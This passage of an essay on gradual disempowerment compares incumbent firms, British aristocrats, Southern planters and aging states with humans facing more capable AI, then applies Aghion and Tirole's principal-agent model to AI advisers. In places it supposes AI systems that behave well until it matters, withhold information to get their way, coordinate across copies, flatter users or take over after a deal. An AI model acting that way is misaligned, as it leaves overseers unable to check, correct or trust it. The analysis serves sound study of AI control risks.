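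*Debating Disruptive Innovation* contains further replies by Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman. Vázquez Sampere objected that the theory has more than four elements, that over 40 articles had already tested it, and that 79 experts were very few for 77 industries. With about one expert per case, any single verdict could easily be wrong, but many would have to be wrong in the same direction to rescue the theory. King himself does not want to discard it, according to the Tuck School of Business's *Deflating Disruption Theory*. He and his co-author see it as a useful warning to managers but a poor tool for prediction.

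The last element matters most for the survival of incumbents. Even among examples chosen to illustrate disruption, 38% of the incumbents did not flounder. The proportion is probably higher among all firms that face a new technology, because writers on disruption rarely collect cases in which little changed.

Gans suggests that the link between new technology and incumbents' failure is weak because incumbents can respond after the threat has become obvious. Microsoft was late to see the importance of web browsers, but by 1998 it had 4,500 people in a division set up to defeat Netscape. The disk drive maker Seagate bought Conner Peripherals, which was ahead in smaller drives. But Control Data, the largest independent supplier of drives for an older class of computer, moved into small drives too late, and in 1989 Seagate bought its drive business as well.

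### The life expectancy of a company

These studies are about moments of technological change. For a baseline, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, examined more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They found that a company's risk of disappearing in a given year was roughly the same whatever its age. If that yearly rate is *λ*, the fraction of companies still listed after *t* years is

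e^(−*λt*)

and half of them are gone after ln(2)/*λ* years. Counting only companies that both appeared and disappeared during the period gives a half-life of about seven years, but this leaves out the longest-lived. Including the survivors gives a *λ* of 0.058, or a half-life of about 12 years. Daepp and colleagues summarise the typical figure as about a decade, and it varies little between industries.

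A constant risk means that a company listed for 50 years is about as likely to vanish next year as one listed for five. Older companies have had more time to build up brands, contacts and capital, which may make them safer, but they may also be more rigid, so that the two effects cancel out. However, companies seem a little safer just after listing, and slightly more of them reach a great age than the formula predicts.

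Owners don't necessarily lose everything when their company "dies" after a decade or so. This study counts a company as dead when it stops reporting sales under its own name, and the most common reason, accounting for 45.1% of deaths, is a merger or acquisition. Bankruptcy accounts for 4.5% and liquidation for 3.5%. If companies could disappear only through bankruptcy or liquidation, and the yearly rates of both stayed the same, the half-life would be about 150 years. That estimate is too high, because some of the acquired companies were close to failure and another 28% of deaths have no specific cause. Still, how long firms hold out depends heavily on whether being acquired counts as losing.

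When one company buys another, the old board loses its authority and the company may lose its name, but the shareholders get cash or shares in the buyer, often at a premium. An acquisition can therefore leave them richer, with their share of the economy intact. Ruling classes and states, whose lifespans the next section examines, can seldom sell their power this way.

### Incumbents and newcomers in the AI industry

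In AI assistants, a newcomer took the lead from much larger firms. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. But OpenAI, founded in 2015, turned it into a mass product with ChatGPT in late 2022. Google had more money, more users and much of the original expertise, so this looks at first like a clear case of an established firm missing its chance.

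The newcomer, OpenAI, still leads Google in measured usage. Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026) describes an analysis of worldwide mobile app data from May 2023 to December 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT had roughly 79% of the market, Google's Gemini about 12%, and Claude, made by the newer company Anthropic, under 1%. The data are a year old and cover only mobile apps, so they leave out both people who use Gemini inside Google's other products and businesses that build AI models into their own software.

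Google has caught up technically, and it had the best image generator for a long time, until OpenAI overtook it in April 2026. Its commercial strategy relies on complementary assets, since it offers Gemini through services that people already use. It earns little from Gemini directly, which a company without those services could hardly afford.

Shares of usage can also differ greatly from shares of revenue. Claude earned more than 40 times as much per user as Gemini. If the market shares are shares of users, Claude's app would have brought in more money than Gemini's with as little as 0.3% of the market.

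None of these companies has had to survive in a shrinking market. Every major release the researchers tracked coincided with growth in the overall market. In late February 2026, millions of people moved to Claude after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, yet OpenAI kept about the same number of active users. The researchers doubt that all the current strategies will keep working once growth slows or capital becomes scarce.

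Whether AI favours incumbents in the rest of the economy depends partly on which assets remain scarce. *Going Headless?* (2026) argues that computing power gives little advantage to firms selling AI for a particular industry, because anyone can rent it. This is less true for the biggest developers. Anthropic, for example, had to tighten its usage limits in 2026 because demand had outrun its infrastructure. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) adds accountability, meaning whatever allows a firm to defend a decision afterwards, to Teece's list of complementary assets. A hospital might pay more for an AI diagnosis that a doctor will answer for. Doctors could keep providing that accountability even when their own diagnoses were worse than the AI's, as long as courts and customers wanted a person to hold responsible.

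*AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) finds that generative AI has mainly encouraged small firms to enter markets, especially those with inexperienced founders, despite fears that it would strengthen large incumbents. But entering a market is much easier than taking it over. *AI and the Economy* (2026) concludes that AI both strengthens incumbents and creates openings for newcomers, and that the balance could differ by industry.

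### Why people may not be able to respond as firms do

An incumbent firm that falls behind can hire or buy the people who are ahead. Mergenthaler recruited specialists in photography, and Disney bought the animation studio Pixar. Newcomers are often willing to cooperate. Gans and two colleagues studied more than 50 years of start-ups in speech recognition. Start-ups that began by using a disruptive technology to compete against incumbents were four times as likely to switch to cooperating with them as those whose technology improved on existing products.

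People can also buy more capable minds, and for much less money, by paying for AI. But when a company buys a start-up, its managers can roughly judge the new staff's work, or consult other specialists if they can't. Human owners of AI might have only other AIs to consult. Buying AI would then formally protect their wealth while giving the AI systems more real authority.

More capable AI might also reduce the value of the complementary assets themselves. Mergenthaler's library was a barrier because designing a thousand good typefaces took people many years. A capable AI might do it in a day, and could perhaps reproduce a company's software, training manuals or market research nearly as fast. Assets that consist of accumulated skill would lose their value first, since a licence, a mine or a place on a regulator's approved list would be harder to reproduce.

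Customers may change as well. *Customer preference discontinuities* (2008) argues that changes in what customers wanted triggered all three transitions in typesetting. Mergenthaler's fonts were valuable because newspapers cared how the type looked to human readers. An AI-run company buying from another would have no obvious reason to care about a familiar brand or a long relationship with a salesperson.

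Above all, courts that neither side controlled protected both incumbents and newcomers. They upheld the trademark on Helvetica and ensured that shareholders were paid when their company was sold. Microsoft and Netscape could not seize each other's offices or imprison each other's engineers. If AI systems come to draft laws, advise judges and run enforcement agencies, human owners would depend for protection on institutions that their rivals helped to operate.

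## How long have ruling classes and states outlasted the source of their strength?

Companies can usually rely on courts that neither they nor their rivals run, but ruling classes run the courts themselves, along with the army and the tax office. One might therefore expect ruling classes to last a long time after losing whatever first made them strong. Writers on AI, including Millidge, often use the British landed aristocracy as an example. Its members lost their economic lead, their control of government and their seats in Parliament at different times, and each loss left records.

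### The British landed aristocracy

Around 1870 about 7,000 men and their families, from dukes to squires with a thousand acres, owned roughly three-quarters of the land in England and Wales. They held most seats in the House of Commons and nearly all in the House of Lords, and they dominated the cabinet. The historian Lawrence Stone gives these figures in his London Review of Books review of David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990). Peers in effect nominated hundreds of members of the Commons, according to The New York Review of Books.

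Farming provided about a third of Britain's national income in 1801 but only a fifth in 1851, and industry had overtaken it by the 1820s. Yet *Aristocrats at Bay*, in First Things, reports Cannadine's argument that landowners were as powerful as ever in the mid-1870s. On that view, they kept full control of the government for about 50 years after industry overtook farming. Some of them also owned coal mines or the land under growing cities, which helped them keep their power.

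Historians disagree about when the landowners' own money ran short. Cannadine puts the collapse between 1875 and 1925, when taxes rose steeply and cheap grain and meat from the Americas pushed down British prices. *Babbled of green fields* (Bentley, 1990) explains that, in Cannadine's account, the political losses followed from the financial ones. Stone admired Cannadine's book but complained that it contained thousands of figures about individuals and almost no statistics about the class.

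Statistics point to a later date, at least for the richest. The historian W. D. Rubinstein, who worked mainly from records of wealth at death, argued that the greatest landowners were richer than the richest businessmen until 1914 or even later. Scott (2021), in *The anatomy of Britain's inter-war super-rich*, used tax files on living people with incomes above £50,000 a year, roughly what £1 million of capital would earn. By 1928 the richest aristocrats, the Dukes of Bedford and Westminster, ranked only seventh and eighth. The shipping magnate Sir John Ellerman, whose father had left £600, had an income of £1,553,000, compared with Bedford's £360,000.

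Landowners made up 9.4% of the millionaires Scott could classify. Rubinstein's figure for 1920 to 1939 is 15.9%, but Scott suspects this is too high, partly because Rubinstein had to add landowners whose estates did not appear in the records. The remaining landed millionaires had an average income almost 50% above that of millionaires in general, according to a tax survey from the early 1930s.

Probate records, which value the estates people leave, are available for more than 3,000 hereditary peers who died between 1858 and 2018. Relative to national income per person, peers' estates began their long decline only among those who inherited their titles after about 1922, soon after the government doubled the top rate of inheritance tax to 40%. The decline closely tracked that of the richest 1%, whose share of Britain's wealth fell from about 70% around 1900 to less than 20% in the early 1980s.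 Even so, in every decade the typical peer in these records left more than £1 million in 2018 money.

These figures don't refute Cannadine. They leave out land held in family settlements, where a farming slump would have done the most damage, and they cover only peers, while many of the families that were ruined were squires. But they suggest that the great families lost much of their share of the country's wealth without becoming poor, which is what relative disempowerment would mean for humanity.

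Landowners lost political power on a different timetable. Parliament widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and in 1872 it introduced the secret ballot, which made it harder for landlords to direct their tenants' votes. Landed families still supplied about 60% of MPs in 1897, and Lord Salisbury, a marquess, was prime minister until 1902. In 1909 the Lords rejected a budget that included new taxes on land. The government responded with the Parliament Act of 1911, which replaced the Lords' veto over most bills with a power to delay them for about two years. The Lords passed the Act because the king had agreed to create enough new peers to outvote them.

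Hereditary peers kept seats in the House of Lords for much longer. In November 1999, 667 of them had to leave and 92 stayed (Politics.co.uk, *House of Lords Act 1999*). Tony Blair's government let the 92 remain temporarily to avoid a rebellion (Telemundo Nebraska, *Lords a-leaving*). This temporary measure lasted more than a quarter of a century (Cowan 2026, *Hereditary peers have left the Lords for the last time*). The *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* received royal assent on 18 March 2026 and took effect on 29 April, at the end of the parliamentary session. The peers won a concession that allowed some of them to stay as life peers.

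| What the landowners had | When they lost it |
|---|---|
| First place in the national economy | By the 1820s |
| Dominance of the Commons and cabinet | Gradually, around the turn of the century |
| The Lords' veto over most bills | 1911 |
| The largest private fortunes | Probably between 1914 and 1928 |
| Most hereditary seats in the Lords | 1999 |
| The last hereditary seats | 2026 |

The British case is a poor test of the reader's objection to Patel, that political power rarely outlasts economic power, because the peers never lost all their economic power. If Rubinstein is right, the greatest landowners were still the richest people in the country when the Lords lost their veto. Their money did not save the veto, because most men could vote by then and the government could get its way without the peers' consent. The more troubling implication is that human owners of an AI economy could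 likewise lose control of the state while still rich.

Most of the peers' seats outlasted their veto by 88 years, and the last ones by 115, mainly because the seats no longer mattered much. But the peers could still delay legislation, which was enough to win them a bargain in 1999 and another in 2026.

Britain's landowners were also treated mildly compared with Russia's. The Bolsheviks abolished noble ranks and private ownership of land within weeks of taking power in 1917. People who cite aristocracies as evidence of staying power tend to think of those that survived, which makes aristocracies look more durable than they were.

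There is also no sign that the people who overtook the landowners were more intelligent, and they had built up stored power of their own. About 42% of the millionaires in Scott's data made their money in eight industries, including shipping, brewing and tobacco, that earned only 15.5% of the country's profits. Scott attributes this mainly to weak competition. Brewers owned the pubs that sold their beer, for example, and Ellerman bought up old shipping lines that had a guaranteed share of the traffic on certain routes.

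*Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism* (Doepke and Zilibotti, 2008) suggests instead that the two classes differed in character. In this theory, middle-class parents worked in trades that rewarded effort and experience, so they raised their children to be patient and hard-working, while families who lived on rents raised theirs to enjoy leisure. If this is right, landowners missed the Industrial Revolution's best opportunities partly because they were secure, and people who lived on dividends from AI might change in the same way. However, the probate records show little sign of a lasting handicap, since peers' fortunes after 1858 moved much like those of other rich people.

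### Buying back lost power

The Lords gave way in 1911, but a ruling class that loses its legal rights can try to get what it wants by lobbying, bribery or force. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions*, built a mathematical model of when this works. In the model, a few landowners face many workers. The landowners want laws that keep wages low, and the workers want a free labour market. In each period, the side with more power chooses the wage laws and decides whether the country will be a democracy in the next period.

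The landowners' power is *φZ*, where *Z* is the total they spend on gaining influence and *φ* is the amount of power that each unit of spending buys. The workers' power is *ω*, which varies at random because nobody can predict how well they will organise. In a democracy they also have a fixed advantage, *η*. The landowners therefore win under a democracy if

*φZ* ≥ *ω* + *η*

Each landowner spends until another pound would bring only a pound of expected benefit. The benefit of winning is the extra profit from low wages, plus the value of not living under democracy in the next period. This benefit is the same whichever regime the country has now, so the landowners aim for the same chance of winning in both. Under democracy, they have to cancel out *η* to get it, which requires each of the *M* landowners to spend an extra *η*/(*φM*).

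Suppose ten landowners face a democratic advantage of 20, and each unit of money buys one unit of power. Together the landowners spend 20 more than before, or 2 each, so they are as likely to win as they were without democracy. The workers have the vote, but their chance of getting higher wages hasn't changed.

The offset is complete only if money buys as much power in a democracy as it did before and low wages are profitable enough to be worth fighting for. If democratic laws make bribery or violence less effective, the landowners recover only part of what they lost. If *η* is large enough, they may give up, and democracy becomes permanent. But a smaller increase in *η* can backfire, because it gives the landowners more reason to avoid democracy, so they spend more on fighting it.

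Acemoglu and Robinson also describe "captured democracy," in which elections can continue for a long time under laws that favor the landowners. This can happen when abolishing democracy takes more power than changing its economic laws. Under certain assumptions, low wages are even more likely in a captured democracy than under the landowners' own rule, because the landowners spend so much trying to restore that rule.

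The landowners in the model can use their wealth to make up for lost rights because they are few and well organised. When their number rises, each gets a smaller part of the gains, contributes less and leaves more of the work to the others. Human owners of capital may be less able to make up for rights lost to AI in this way, because humanity is large and not well organised, while the copies of a single AI system might behave almost like one landowner. An AI that was better at persuasion would also get more influence for its money, which in the model means a higher *φ* and a better chance of control. Human voters would then be in the workers' position, with a legal advantage that the AI could spend money to cancel out.

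### The American South

Acemoglu and Robinson's main historical example is the planters of the American South. They lost the Civil War in 1865, the people they had enslaved were freed, and black men soon gained the vote. But the planters kept their land, because President Andrew Johnson blocked a proposal to give freed families 40 acres each. Alabama's legislature passed a vagrancy law and a law against "enticing" workers away from their employers, and the Ku Klux Klan used terror to keep black labourers on the plantations. After the federal government withdrew its troops in 1877, Southern states used poll taxes and literacy tests to take the vote away from black people and many poor whites.

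The historian Jonathan Wiener traced the richest planter families in five Alabama counties. About 43% of them kept their place in the local elite across the Civil War, compared with 47% in the decade before it. The elite was never very stable, since more than half the families dropped out in each period, but losing the war made little difference to the turnover. Defeat did leave the planters dominating a region that had fallen further behind the rest of the country. Southern income per person fell from about 70% of the US average before the war to about half, and stayed there until the 1940s.

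Their system broke down about a century after the war. Black workers left the South in large numbers from the 1940s, and machines took over much of the cotton picking in the 1950s. The civil rights movement, the Supreme Court and Congress then made it much harder for planters to control elections, above all through the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

This ending fits awkwardly with the gradual disempowerment thesis that people have influence largely because others need their labour. The planters had worked hardest to control black Southerners when they most needed their labour, and had less reason to do so once machines could pick the cotton. Being dispensable may have helped the workers win their rights, partly because they could find jobs in Northern cities. But people whom AI made dispensable might have nowhere comparable to go.

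The South is also a poor test of how stored power fares against superior cognition. Most Southern states had forbidden enslaved people to get an education, so the planters had more schooling than the people they dominated, as well as more political experience and land. The federal government was strong enough to stop the planters but had mostly given up trying.

Acemoglu and Robinson see a similar pattern in Latin America, where they report that 48 Central American presidents descended from one conquistador, Cristóbal de Alfaro. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because after four centuries one man can have an enormous number of descendants, many of whom may never have come near the presidency.

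### Families that lost their property

The planters kept their land, but some elites have lost most of what they owned. The economists Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson used census records to compare white Southern households that were equally rich in 1860 but held different amounts of their wealth in slaves. By 1870, after abolition, the larger slaveholders were substantially poorer than the others. But their sons had almost caught up by 1900, and their grandsons had caught up completely by 1940. The census stopped recording wealth after 1870, so the later comparisons depend largely on evidence such as people's occupations. Marriages and connections with other elite families seem to have helped the recovery more than inherited business skills did.

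China's Communists made a much more thorough attempt to level a society. They took land from landlords and rich peasants and gave it to the poor. During the Cultural Revolution they also closed universities and many schools, which removed another way for elite families to get ahead. Using archives, census data and a household survey, Alberto Alesina and colleagues found that these policies made people more equal for a time. But the grandchildren of the old elite now earn about 16% more than others of their generation and have about 11% more years of schooling. The researchers think that families passed on skills and values, and that some of their social ties survived.

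In both countries, then, families rebuilt an advantage from things that nobody could confiscate. This is only partly encouraging, because an income 16% above other people's doesn't make a family part of a ruling class, and the landlords' grandchildren don't govern China. The recovery also took two generations, in economies that still rewarded human skill and connections. If AIs took people's property, those skills and connections might have lost their value too.

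### How long states last

In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) studied the lifespans of hundreds of premodern states, using methods normally applied to deaths among living things or failures in machines. They found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. By contrast, Daepp and colleagues found that a company's yearly risk of disappearing is about the same at any age.

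States therefore seem to become more fragile as they age, even without a cleverer rival. Scheffer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, which they do not present as findings, including environmental damage, growing inequality and institutions that enrich a few people at everyone else's expense. The risk eventually levelled off, so a state in its fourth century was in about as much danger as one in its third, and states had no fixed maximum age.

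These are averages across states with all kinds of neighbours. The Ottoman Empire and Qing China are closer to an incumbent facing a stronger rival, and both survived long after falling behind. The Ottomans were clearly weaker than Russia by 1774, when they had to accept a humiliating peace, but their sultans reigned for almost 150 more years, until 1922. The Qing dynasty decisively lost its first war with Britain in 1842 but lasted another 70 years, until 1912.

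The Ottoman Empire outlasted its military strength with help from other powers. In 1832 the army of Muhammad Ali, the sultan's governor in Egypt, crushed the main Ottoman force and could have marched on Constantinople. Russia, the empire's old enemy, sent troops to protect the city. In 1840 Britain and other powers forced Muhammad Ali to give up Syria, and in 1854 Britain and France went to war with Russia on the sultan's side. Each power preferred a weak sultan to a strong rival in control of the route between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean.

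China's rivals behaved similarly. British and French troops occupied Beijing in 1860 and forced the Qing to accept new treaties. Within two years they were helping the same dynasty defend Shanghai against the Taiping rebels, because the treaties would be worth little if the government that signed them collapsed.

Such protection lasts only while the stronger powers can't agree on how to divide the weaker state. Russia, Prussia and Austria agreed on how to divide Poland, and by 1795 they had taken all of it. Britain and France had protected the Ottoman Empire, but they planned its partition after it joined Germany's side in the First World War. Competing AI developers or AI systems might similarly preserve human institutions as long as each feared that another would take them over. People would then depend on a rivalry that they might not be able to prolong.

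The Qing dynasty, by contrast, fell mainly to its own subjects. To defeat the Taiping rebels, the court had let provincial officials raise and pay their own armies, and it never fully recovered the authority it gave them. In 1911 most of the southern and central provinces declared independence. The court called back the general Yuan Shikai to save it, but he negotiated the emperor's abdication instead. The six-year-old emperor kept his title and lived in the Forbidden City until 1924.

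We remember the Ottoman and Qing empires partly because they lasted. The Aztec and Inca empires, which faced Europeans at a greater disadvantage, fell much faster. The Ottomans and the Qing were as intelligent as their rivals but lacked modern industry, weapons and public finances. A country could acquire these, as Japan did within a few decades of 1868, but people might have no similar way to catch up with AI.

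Both governments gave up considerable real authority to survive. After the Ottoman state stopped paying its debts in the 1870s, its European creditors gained the right to collect several of its taxes, including those on salt and spirits. In China the customs service belonged to the emperor, but an Irishman, Robert Hart, ran it for more than four decades with a largely foreign senior staff. The court kept him on because he was honest and brought in a great deal of money. Under Hart, the service only assessed the duties, and Chinese officials held the money. When the dynasty collapsed, his successor took control of the revenue as well.

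## When does an abler adviser come to decide in the principal's place?

The Qing court could have dismissed Robert Hart, but it would have struggled to find anyone who could run the customs service as well. Rulers have always faced this problem when they employed people who knew more than they did. The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of it in *Bureaucracy*, part of a book published after his death in 1920. He wrote that a political master is always a "dilettante facing the expert" when dealing with trained officials. It makes little difference whether the master is a king, a president, a parliament or a whole electorate with the power to remove officials.

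Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom. By Weber's account, officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur, so they came to nothing even though Frederick kept all his legal powers.

Officials add to their advantage through secrecy. They resist a parliament's attempts to gather expert information for itself, because a badly informed parliament is a weak one. Weber concluded that a constitutional king often has more influence over his officials than an absolute monarch does, because he learns from public criticism what they are doing, while the absolute monarch has to rely on the officials themselves. An owner whose only information about an AI system comes from that system is in the absolute monarch's position.

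Weber did not think experts always win. Some economies depended on slaves, but this did not give the slaves power. A ruler is also fairly strong against officials who live on their salaries, because ambitious juniors are waiting to replace them. AI systems resemble these officials, since they own nothing and a company can replace one model with another.

Rulers also formed councils of experts who kept one another in check. The councils were cumbersome and disappeared once governments needed quick, clear decisions. People could similarly have several AI systems check one another's advice, but they would lose some of the speed that makes AI attractive. The systems would also need different weaknesses and no common interest in misleading their owner.

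### A model of rubber-stamping

Weber's account doesn't specify how able an adviser has to be before he takes over. Aghion and Tirole give a more exact answer in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). In their model, a principal hires an agent to investigate several possible projects. The projects all look alike at first, and some are so bad that doing nothing is better than choosing blindly. The principal has formal authority, so she can always overrule the agent.

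She learns what all the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent learns it with probability *e*. Each can raise this probability by making more effort, which is costly. If the principal is informed, she chooses her favourite project, which is worth *B* to her. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average. The fraction *α* measures how well his choices serve her interests. She accepts the recommendation, because *αB* is more than the zero she would get from doing nothing. If neither of them is informed, no project goes ahead. Her expected payoff is therefore

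*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of her effort. The agent has real authority when he is informed and she isn't, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

Being informed brings her *B*, while relying on the agent brings her *eαB* on average. The difference, (1 − *αe*)*B*, is what her own investigation is worth to her, and she makes more effort until the extra cost equals it. Suppose that *B* is 1, the cost is *E*²/2, and the agent's ability *e* is fixed. The extra cost of raising *E* is then *E* itself, so she chooses

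*E* = 1 − *αe*

She checks less as the agent becomes abler or more trustworthy.

| Situation | *α* | *e* | *E* | Agent's real authority | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted agent of moderate ability | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Trusted agent of high ability | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Interests diverge, and she checks more | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
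| Interests diverge, but she can't check more | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

When the trusted agent improves, the principal's payoff rises by more than a third, although she now makes far fewer of the decisions. She is right to investigate less, because investigating as much as before would lower her payoff. If the agent's interests then diverge from hers, she gets 0.52 if she can go back to checking and 0.36 if she can't. With no agent, she would have investigated everything herself and got 0.5.

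An adviser gains little control from ability alone. A very able adviser whose interests differ from the principal's has less real authority than a trusted adviser of moderate ability, as long as the principal knows about the difference and can act on it. She checks an adviser least when he is both able and trusted, so she is least prepared if that adviser later changes.

She could end up in the last row in two ways. First, she may not notice that *α* has fallen. The model rules this out by assuming that she knows *α*, but an AI that behaved well until it mattered could keep her from noticing. Second, she may have lost the ability to check. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) describes a model in which a firm may refuse to delegate to an AI that outperforms its workers, because delegating would give the workers less reason to develop their own judgement. A few years after delegating anyway,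 a firm may have nobody on staff who can tell good advice from bad.

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that this loss could become permanent for governments. Rebuilding human expertise would take money and years of effort, and it would have to compete with AI systems that already did the work. In his simulations, the point of no return is 15 to 20 years away, or 25 to 35 with formal procedures for contesting AI decisions. These numbers come from the model's assumptions, so they illustrate the mechanism but are poor evidence of how fast it would happen.

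The example simplifies Aghion and Tirole's model by keeping *e* fixed. In the original, a human agent makes less effort when he expects his boss to overrule him. A firm can therefore gain by giving a manager more subordinates than she can supervise properly, since they work harder when they know she is too busy to interfere. An AI system's effort may not depend on how closely people watch it. If so, firms that use AI lose this reason for loose supervision, although loose supervision is still cheaper.

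### Overload, urgency and secrecy

If the principal has *m* identical agents and her costs depend on her total effort, she chooses effort *E* = (1 − *αe*)/*m* for each. When the agents are very able and trusted, going from one to ten reduces how often she is informed about each one's work from 24% to 2.4% of the time, and raises each agent's real authority from 0.72 to 0.93. This matters for AI because adding another agent is cheap but doesn't give the supervisor more time.

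Owners also tend to leave the checking to one another. If ten equal partners shared the profits from one agent's work, each would be informed only 2% of the time, and the chance that at least one was informed would be about 18%, compared with 24% for a single owner. Shareholders in a large company have even less reason to investigate, since each gets a tiny fraction of the benefit.

Urgent decisions also favour the agent. Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who investigates a product only after the agent proposes it, and who loses profit while she investigates. The sooner the product will become obsolete, the less time she spends investigating. If she trusts the agent enough, she approves the proposal without looking at it. They compare this to company directors who first see the annual report when they have to approve it.

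The agent can also influence how much the principal knows. Suppose he gets a fraction *β* of his best payoff when she chooses her favourite project. When she doesn't choose, he gets his own way with probability *e*. Sharing information makes her more likely to choose, so he gains from it only if *β* is greater than *e*. If *β* is 0.8, the moderately able agent shares what he knows, while the very able one keeps it to himself. This gives a reason for the secrecy that Weber observed, and implies that improving an agent can make him less forthcoming even if his interests stay the same. It would apply to an AI only if the AI cared about getting its own way.

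In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent who cannot be overruled always benefits from a better-informed principal, because he risks nothing by telling her what he knows. She could therefore get more information by giving up her right to decide, but they doubt this would hold in more realistic versions of the model.

Even an honest agent can have a lot of influence by choosing what to present. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that an AI system that selects the options and describes the trade-offs can limit which decisions a person is likely to reach. A minister who always picks one of three proposals makes a real choice each time, but whoever wrote them has ruled out every other option.

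A principal can also let the agent act without approval and keep the right to stop him later, as Congress can impeach a president. She will use this right only when stopping him would do her more good than harm. The member of the Delaware company is in this position with its AI. As more of the company's contracts and records come to depend on the AI, replacing it becomes more expensive, so she will tolerate worse decisions before she does so.

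### Do smarter agents take more from their principals?

The example suggests that a better agent usually makes the principal better off. Robin Hanson makes a similar point in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, drawing on economists' large literature on principals and agents. Because principals can't see everything their agents know and do, agents can earn agency rents, payments beyond what they would need to do the job. Hanson expects these rents to grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If AI doubled what people got done, it might also double what they lost to their agents, but they would still be better off.

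Hanson was responding to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to become very good at goals that are easy to measure. Companies, for instance, would pursue profit more effectively, increasingly by manipulating customers. Advisers would convince investors who wanted to do good that they were succeeding. Hanson objected that the literature has not found smarter agents to be more of a problem, other things being equal. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and their models still produce modest rents. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to manage the kingdom, and suspected that the child would do better with more capable managers.

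Critics replied that in these models the principal is usually perfectly rational too. One critic asked for models in which only the agent is perfectly rational, and Hanson gave search results and three papers. The critic answered that in those papers either the agent was the less rational party or both were equally limited. A wider search, including questions to several contract theorists, found only two papers with a less rational principal. The microeconomist Takuro Yamashita explained that economists have mostly studied questions for which a less rational agent is the natural assumption.

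The usual models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Another microeconomist, Daniel Garrett, said it would be easy to write a model without this assumption. A principal might reward an AI for reducing carbon dioxide without realising that one way to do so would kill everyone. He suggested that economists have rarely studied such cases because the conclusion is obvious. The modest rents in the literature are therefore weak evidence about a principal who can't foresee what her agent might do, although they give no reason to expect a disaster.

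Christiano has since said that his scenario doesn't need unusually large rents, because AIs could use ordinary ones to gain influence. People might still become richer in absolute terms, as Americans do from trade with a growing China, unless there is a conflict. But their share of influence would fall, which is relative disempowerment. Any rents that AIs could save would be leakage of the kind Millidge describes.

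Much of the dispute is therefore about two different losses, one of payoff and the other of control. In the worked example, improving the trusted agent raises the principal's payoff from 0.58 to 0.79, as Hanson would expect, but it also raises the agent's real authority from 0.20 to 0.72. The child monarch could likewise have a richer kingdom and less say in running it. The theory of agency rents doesn't settle whether the child could take back control on growing up.

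Hanson also argues that agents are harder to control if they can hide what they do, have no close substitutes or can easily coordinate with one another. Competition between copies of an AI might keep rents low, because a principal could hire another copy whenever one asked for too much. But replacing an AI with a copy that has the same goals gives her little protection, and copies might coordinate unusually easily.

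### Would leaders with truthful AI keep control?

Tom Davidson, who doubts that AIs will come to own most wealth, makes a related argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that most citizens could lose influence over a state that no longer needs their labour. But he finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose control if AI systems were aligned, meaning they reliably did what the people in charge of them wanted.

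These leaders would have truthful, superhumanly intelligent assistants that would tell them if their decisions were leading to disaster. The leaders would want to know, because they would be about to lose their own power. Davidson thinks they could agree to limit competition among themselves, because there are perhaps a few dozen of them and they deal with one another repeatedly. He also thinks handing decisions to aligned AI could increase people's effective control, because they would be more likely to get the results they wanted. He compares insisting on human decisions to letting a ten-year-old make them.

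In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Davidson is describing an agent with an *α* close to 1. If *α* is 1 and *e* is 0.95, the principal is informed, and so decides for herself, only 5% of the time, while the agent has real authority 90% of the time. She still gets nearly everything she wants, with a payoff of 0.95, higher than in any row of the table. But she depends completely on *α* staying high, and the agent is her main source of information about whether it has.

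Jan Kulveit and his co-authors replied that it matters whom the AIs are aligned to. If a government's AIs serve the state as an institution, the officials at the top may end up just approving what the AIs recommend, much as Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name though he has almost no say in it. If the AIs serve the president personally, the country becomes a dictatorship, which other officials and citizens would resist. Davidson asked why officeholders wouldn't see this coming and change the AIs' goals. His objection is reasonable for a president who controls the AIs directly, but less convincing for a large government, where changing the AIs' goals might need the agreement of many departments that each relied on them.

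One co-author's main objection was that making AI safe may also make it much less capable, so leaders who insisted on safe systems would fall behind their competitors. In the model, an agent with an *α* of only 0.5 but an *e* of 0.95 gives the principal a payoff of 0.61, slightly better than the 0.58 she gets from the more loyal agent of moderate ability, so leaders might be tempted to give up some loyalty for capability. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. A very capable agent may encounter better opportunities than its principal ever would, so it can be rational to use one that is somewhat misaligned.

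Leaders could also knowingly give up the long-term future. The same co-author imagines someone who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over afterwards. Once some leaders make such deals, others have to match them to stay competitive. They would all benefit from an agreement to stop, but they would still have to agree on how to divide the gains, and no division is obviously correct.

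Davidson tried to make the best case against his own view. Customers might prefer AI that flatters them, and governments might prefer AI that justifies their policies. Developers could then stop offering AI that is truthful on awkward subjects, and eventually even their own employees might not have it. Rival countries would also struggle to trust each other's systems. To verify a foreign system, a country's own AI would have to inspect the foreign system's code and training data, but the other country wouldn't give that access to an AI it had not verified itself.

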